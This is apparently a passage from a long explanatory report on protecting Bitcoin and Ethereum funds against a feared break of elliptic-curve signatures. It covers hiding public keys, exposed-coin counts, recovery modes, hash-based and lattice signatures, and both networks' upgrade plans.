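According to Wise, Drake wanted this final sweep to happen in the same block as the payment if possible. On Bitcoin that is easy, because a payment uses up the whole coin and returns the change, which many wallets already send to a new address. In 2008, Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, recommended using a new key pair for each transaction, though his reason was privacy.

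Carol's coins are vulnerable for about ten minutes, between the broadcast and the next block. An attack that took a week per key, Drake's own example, would be about a thousand times too slow to steal them in that time. A further improvement of ten bits would close that gap and make spending unsafe too. Carol should also offer a reasonable fee, because a payment with a very low one can wait for days while her public key is visible and the coins are still at the old address.

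Drake wanted the largest holders to move first, because a thief who can recover only a few keys would target the ones holding the most. A few companies could protect a large share of the coins this way. Coinbase alone stores about 5% of all bitcoin (Torpey, 2026, *Coinbase Lays Out How It Thinks Bitcoin Should Prepare*). An exchange can keep most of its holdings at addresses it rarely signs from and use a much smaller wallet for daily withdrawals.

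In *Ethereum's quantum plan Before Q-Day with Justin Drake*, Drake said he thought Nakamoto's coins would protect small holders. Nakamoto's roughly one million bitcoin are in lots of 50, each with its own exposed key, so a thief would have to break about 20,000 keys to take them all. That would take about 140 days at ten minutes per key, or more than 380 years at a week per key. In the meantime, someone with much less than 50 bitcoin at an address would be a poor target.

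This protection could fall short in two ways. If a new method saved as much work on bulk attacks as the rho method does, breaking all 20,000 keys would take only about 140 times as much work as breaking one. If the first key took a week, all of them would take less than three years. A thief might also leave Nakamoto's coins alone because so many people watch them. Drake said in the same interview that an attacker might start with coins whose theft nobody would notice.

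### How many coins have exposed keys

Stone reports that Rafael Schultze-Kraft, a co-founder of the data company Glassnode, counted about 6.26 million bitcoin with visible public keys. That is about 31% of the supply, worth roughly $340 billion at early December prices. The share has grown from 24.8% in early 2021, even though the quantum threat was well known during those years.

About 4.33 million of these bitcoin are exposed because their owners received money at an address after spending from it. The other 1.94 million are at types of address that reveal the public key from the start, including 1.71 million at very old ones. Coinbase's quantum advisory board made a somewhat higher estimate of about 7 million in total, close to the figure in Google's March paper.

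Bunker mode could protect most of the first group, whose owners have presumably used their keys fairly recently. Many of the oldest coins belong to Nakamoto or to people who lost their keys long ago, and nobody can move those. A thief who stole and sold 1.7 million bitcoin, worth about $90 billion, would also drive down the price of other owners' coins, including Carol's, even though her key was safe.

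### Why Ethereum accounts fit the advice less well

An Ethereum account holds a balance, like a bank account, rather than separate coins. If Carol has 10 ether and pays Dave 1, the other 9 stay in her account, whose public key everyone can now see. She can move the rest to a new account with a second payment, and if she broadcasts both payments together, one block can include both.

But she may also own a dozen kinds of token, and each usually needs its own transfer and fee. She may be unable to move some things at all, because a smart contract may accept only her old account as its administrator or always pay out to that address. After her next payment, she would have to move everything again.

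She could also expose the new public key without paying anybody. Many Ethereum websites ask visitors to log in by signing a short message, and anyone who has the message and the signature can calculate the public key. So several websites may have the public key of an account that has never sent a payment.

Large holders have a better option, because they often keep assets in a smart contract that several people control together. The contract lists the authorised keys, and the owners can replace them without moving the assets. They could sign with a set of keys once and swap them for fresh ones in the same transaction.

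Eli Ben-Sasson, a co-founder of the Ethereum company StarkWare, objected more broadly that Ethereum relies on elliptic curves for much more than payments, including its validators, many of its contracts and its data commitments, and nobody can protect those by changing address. StarkWare sells proof systems based on hash functions, so Ben-Sasson gains if people abandon curves. But *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum*, on Ethereum's own website, supports his point. It lists four areas that need new cryptography, and account signatures are only one of them.

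Hundreds of thousands of computers, called validators, vote on which blocks to accept. They vote all the time, so they can't keep their public keys hidden. Someone who recovered enough of their private keys could forge votes and make the network accept two contradictory histories.

Solving one discrete logarithm would undermine all the data commitments, known as KZG commitments. Each one is a short fingerprint of a large block of data. To make it, a computer treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates the polynomial at a number τ that nobody is supposed to know. If τ were 4, the data (3, 2) would give 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. But (7, 1) also gives 7 + 1 × 4 = 11, so anyone who knew τ could pass off one set of data as the other. The network publishes the point τG so that people can make commitments without knowing τ, but solving the discrete logarithm of τG would reveal it.

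Ben-Sasson is right that bunker mode does nothing about these weaknesses. But it still matters who holds Carol's key, because people would notice an attack on the validators and could agree to restart the ledger from an earlier point, where her ether would still be hers. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, says this could partly repair the damage from forged signatures, but that people would dispute which payments were genuine and reversing them would have a high cost. Ben-Sasson's objection hardly applies to Bitcoin, because its miners compete by computing hashes instead of signing votes.

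### Shared keys, botched moves and a wider collapse

Zach Herbert, who runs a company that makes bitcoin wallets, pointed out that many supposedly hidden public keys are already exposed. A modern wallet calculates all its keys from one starting secret. It can also export an extended public key, which lets another program work out every public key in part of the wallet, including those of addresses that have never paid anyone. People give extended public keys to accountants, apps that track their balance and the servers behind their wallets.

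The toy curve from the start of this report shows why this is dangerous. Say the wallet's main private key is 4, with public key 4G = (12, 1). To make a new key, the wallet hashes some data from the extended public key to get an offset, say 3. The new private key is 4 + 3 = 7, and the new public key is (12, 1) + 3G = (2, 7). Anyone with the extended public key can calculate the new public key, because that doesn't require the main private key.

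If Carol later spends from the new address and a thief recovers its private key, 7, the thief can subtract the offset to get 4 and then calculate all the other private keys in that part of the wallet, including those for fresh addresses.

Carol can avoid this by starting a new wallet with a new secret and keeping its extended public key to herself, though she would lose the convenience of checking her balance through somebody else's server. The thief also needs a copy of the extended public key, which isn't on the blockchain. So Herbert's point doesn't defeat the advice, but it means a fresh address from an old wallet may not be enough.

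Vitalik Buterin was more worried about mistakes. According to Stone, he said he had lost more to botched moves than to hackers. Bunker mode also makes one common precaution harder. Before moving all their coins, careful owners often send a small sum to the new address and spend it, to check that they control the address. In bunker mode, that test would reveal the public key. They can instead erase the new wallet, restore it from the written backup and check that it produces the same address.

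Taylor Monahan, who investigates cryptocurrency wallet thefts, argued that a general break of this kind of cryptography would compromise far more than coins. Yehuda Lindell had made a similar point about bank websites and forged software. Forged software could hurt Carol too, because a thief who can sign a fake update for her wallet program could steal the key no matter how well she had hidden it. A wallet on a device that stays offline would be safer.

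But Drake expects a stage at which some blockchains are exposed while much of the internet is still untouched, EconoTimes reports. If recovering a key cost $1 million, few criminals would pay that for the key to an ordinary shop's website, but many would pay it for the key to an address that held $100 million. Bunker mode would be most useful at that stage. Even if everything did collapse at once, Carol would still be better off with a hidden key than an exposed one.

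### A recovery mode built in advance

Haseeb Qureshi's main complaint about bunker mode was that it protects coins only until they are moved, while exchanges, traders and lending programs have to sign all day. His alternative was the hash-based backup signature, which he called a cryptographic recovery mode.

In such a system, Carol could first use her ordinary key to register a backup key with the network, then go on paying people with ECDSA as before. If someone broke ECDSA, the network would accept only signatures from backup keys. A thief who recovered her old private key from its exposed public key could no longer use it.

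Carol would have to register her backup before a break, because afterward a thief could also sign with her ordinary key, and nothing would distinguish the thief's registration from hers. Somebody would also have to decide when to start requiring the backups. A thief who stole slowly and quietly might take a great deal before anyone was sure that ECDSA had failed, and a false alarm would lock out everybody who hadn't registered.

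Torpey reports that Coinbase would welcome something similar on Bitcoin, with a transitional stage in which either an ordinary key or a post-quantum key can spend the same coins. This would give owners time to test the new keys, but it wouldn't add protection while the ordinary key still works.

There may also be a way to help people who never registered. Most modern wallets compute each private key by hashing a longer secret, the seed. A thief who works out a private key from its public key still can't undo the hash to find the seed. In 2024 Buterin suggested that after a quantum emergency, Ethereum could require owners to prove they know their seeds without revealing them. The same test would work after a classical break. It wouldn't protect the oldest bitcoin, because early wallets generated each private key at random, without a seed.

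Qureshi's plan is better than bunker mode for people who spend often, and it would also work for reused accounts. But a network has to write, test and adopt it first, while Carol can move her coins today. Someone with large savings could use bunker mode until a recovery mode exists.

### Signatures made from hashes

For the "post-AI cryptography" that Drake considers the only safe way out of bunker mode, he prefers signatures made entirely from hash functions.

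The simplest hash-based signature scheme dates from the 1970s. To sign a single yes or no, Carol first picks two random secrets and publishes the hash of each. She then reveals the first secret to sign "yes" or the second to sign "no". Anyone can hash the secret she reveals and compare the result with what she published. To change her "yes" to a "no", a forger would have to reverse the hash function to find the second secret.

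A payment's fingerprint has 256 bits, so Carol needs 256 pairs of secrets and reveals one from each pair. At 32 bytes per secret, her signature takes 8,192 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA. She can use the pairs only once, because signing a second payment with them would reveal both secrets in about half of the pairs, and a forger could start to combine the revealed secrets into signatures she never made.

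Newer schemes combine many one-time keys in a tree of hashes and use the root as a single long-lasting public key. In a stateful scheme, the wallet records which one-time keys it has used. This is efficient but risky, because a wallet restored from an old backup may use a key twice. A stateless scheme picks keys at random from so many that it needs no record, but its signatures are larger.

Ethereum's developers plan to use both stateful and stateless schemes. Validators will sign with a stateful scheme called leanXMSS, which suits them because they vote on a fixed timetable and can use it to work out which key comes next. For ordinary accounts, a draft proposal specifies leanSPHINCS, from a stateless family, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum's EIP-8288 Draft Omits leanPCS From Signature Plan*.

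On 24 November, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation also recommended Keccak-256, the hash function Ethereum already uses for addresses, over four other candidates. Danga (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'*, reports that they wanted the function with the largest public record of attempted attacks and a wide margin of safety. They rejected BLAKE3, which is faster, because fewer people have tried to break it and it mixes its input for only seven rounds. Drake warns that a record of failed attacks counts for less than it used to. The wide safety margin is the better of their two reasons because it helps even against an attack nobody has thought of.

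### The case for lattices

Lattice-based signatures are the main alternative. Two of the schemes Coinbase wants Bitcoin's developers to evaluate, ML-DSA and FN-DSA, are lattice-based. SLH-DSA and SHRINCS use only hash functions.

| Scheme | What it relies on | Size of one signature |
|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | elliptic curves | about 64 bytes |
| SHRINCS | hash functions | from 324 bytes |
| FN-DSA | lattices | about 666 bytes |
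| ML-DSA | lattices | 2,420 bytes |
| SLH-DSA | hash functions | 7,856 bytes |

The figures are for the smallest standard version of each scheme. Size matters because every computer on the network has to download and store each signature. A Bitcoin block holds about 7,000 simple payments, but it would hold fewer than 500 if each carried an SLH-DSA signature. SHRINCS, from the research arm of the Bitcoin company Blockstream, has much smaller signatures because it is normally stateful. Wallets that have lost their record can use a larger stateless signature instead.

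Buterin had expressed doubts about lattices in October, when he urged people to reduce their exposure to "potentially AI-vulnerable cryptography". Lattices, like curves, have rich mathematical structure, and Drake groups the two as "algebraic cryptography". The lattice papers that Anthropic published on 30 November gave Buterin's doubts some support, though they don't make it practical to attack any lattice scheme in use.

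The Ethereum Foundation preferred hash functions before these worries arose. Its *lean Ethereum* (2025) already called hash-based cryptography the ideal foundation for the network, partly because it suits the compact proofs that Ethereum increasingly uses. So the choice of hashes isn't independent evidence that lattices are vulnerable.

There are good reasons to keep lattices anyway. NIST and Anthropic both still recommend the standard schemes. Coinbase and many of its customers split each private key among several machines, which sign together without ever assembling the key, so a thief has to break into more than one. The algebraic structure that worries Buterin makes this much easier than it is with hash-based signatures. Web browsers also need a way to agree on a secret with a stranger, and hash functions alone aren't known to be enough for that, so the internet will depend on lattices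 even if blockchains don't.

A blockchain that needs only signatures can avoid relying on lattices by using hash-based signatures, the more cautious choice for coins that may sit for decades. But for a company that splits its keys, the immediate risk of ordinary theft may outweigh the remote risk of a new attack on lattices. Coinbase therefore has good reason to ask that Bitcoin separate the rules for holding coins from the signature scheme, so that developers can replace a scheme that turns out to be weak.

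### Ethereum's timetable

The Foundation announced on 23 November that protection against quantum computers and AI was now its first priority. Its plan, PQAI ("post-quantum, post-AI"), would replace ECDSA, the validators' BLS signatures and the KZG commitments with hash-based systems. Drake said each part would come with a formal proof that the software is correct.

Validators are a large part of the difficulty because the network can't merge hash-based signatures as it does BLS ones. Hash-based signatures lack the algebraic structure this requires. The developers therefore plan to use a program called leanVM to check a large batch of signatures and produce one short proof that all of them were valid. EconoTimes' *Ethereum's leanVM Seeks to Bundle Post-Quantum Validator Signatures* notes a warning in the draft that this work could become concentrated among operators with powerful hardware.

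Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation Shifts Priority to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a machine-written summary of the announcement, says developers consider the change more complex than the Merge, Ethereum's September 2022 switch from mining to validators. Staking pools, shared wallets and many contracts will need rewriting. The Foundation has doubled its protocol security team, and developers are postponing other features.

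Drake wants the new system in place by December 2028. The Foundation has an internal deadline of 2029 and will review the timetable in January. Neither date covers moving people's wallets to the new signatures, which is a separate job, as Maldonado (2026) points out in *Ethereum apunta a diciembre de 2028 para su salto postcuántico*.

Some help may arrive earlier with Hegotá, one of Ethereum's next upgrades, which is due to let each account choose its own signature scheme. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum (ETH) Developers Set 2029 Quantum-Safe Target as Hegotá Upgrade Plans Continue*, this would let people adopt post-quantum keys without waiting for the whole network to switch, although Hegotá isn't itself the quantum-resistance upgrade. In early December, developers were aiming to put the main PQAI changes in the upgrade after Hegotá, provisionally called I*. An Ethereum Foundation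 roadmap puts support for checking post-quantum signatures in J*, the upgrade after that, and signature bundling in M*. If I* is now the target, the developers have brought a lot of work forward and have less time to test it.

### Bitcoin's drafts

Bitcoin has no comparable schedule. Its main proposal, BIP-360, is still a draft. It would create a type of address that works much like the "bc1p" kind but records only a hash, so the public key stays hidden until the owner spends. That would make bunker mode available to more people, but Bitcoin also needs a new signature scheme to give them a way out of it.

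A second draft, BIP-361, covers coins whose owners don't move them. It would first stop anyone from sending coins to vulnerable addresses and later freeze the coins still there, unless the owners could use a quantum-safe rescue method. Many bitcoin owners would regard a freeze as confiscation. In his 2025 interview, Drake said that freezing the coins would prevent a thief from dumping them on the market but would damage Bitcoin's reputation for strong property rights. Coinbase wants to settle the question of a freeze separately so that it doesn't delay protection for everyone else.

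In August a StarkWare researcher made a quantum-resistant payment under Bitcoin's existing rules, but Torpey considers the method an emergency exit rather than a full solution. A full solution might take years, judging by Taproot, the upgrade that introduced "bc1p" addresses. Developers proposed it in January 2018, and it took effect in November 2021, although hardly anyone opposed it.

### Why a small chance of an early break matters

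Drake's worst case was "months", and he later described a risk window of 2027 to 2028. Even if developers met his target for replacing Ethereum's signatures, the network would use its present ones for nearly all of that window. If someone broke ECDSA in the spring of 2027, the replacement would be more than a year and a half away. Developers could speed up the work, but they would be changing the most sensitive part of the software while thieves were emptying accounts.

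The delay also lets a small annual risk add up. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a break is 1% a year. Counting from Drake's post, the total chance would be about 2% by December 2028 and about 3% by the end of 2029. If thieves took a tenth of the exposed bitcoin before anyone could stop them, the loss would be about $34 billion, and a 2% chance of that is an expected loss of about $700 million. By Glassnode's count, more than two-thirds of the exposed coins are at reused addresses, so their owners could remove most of that risk now without waiting for either network to upgrade.
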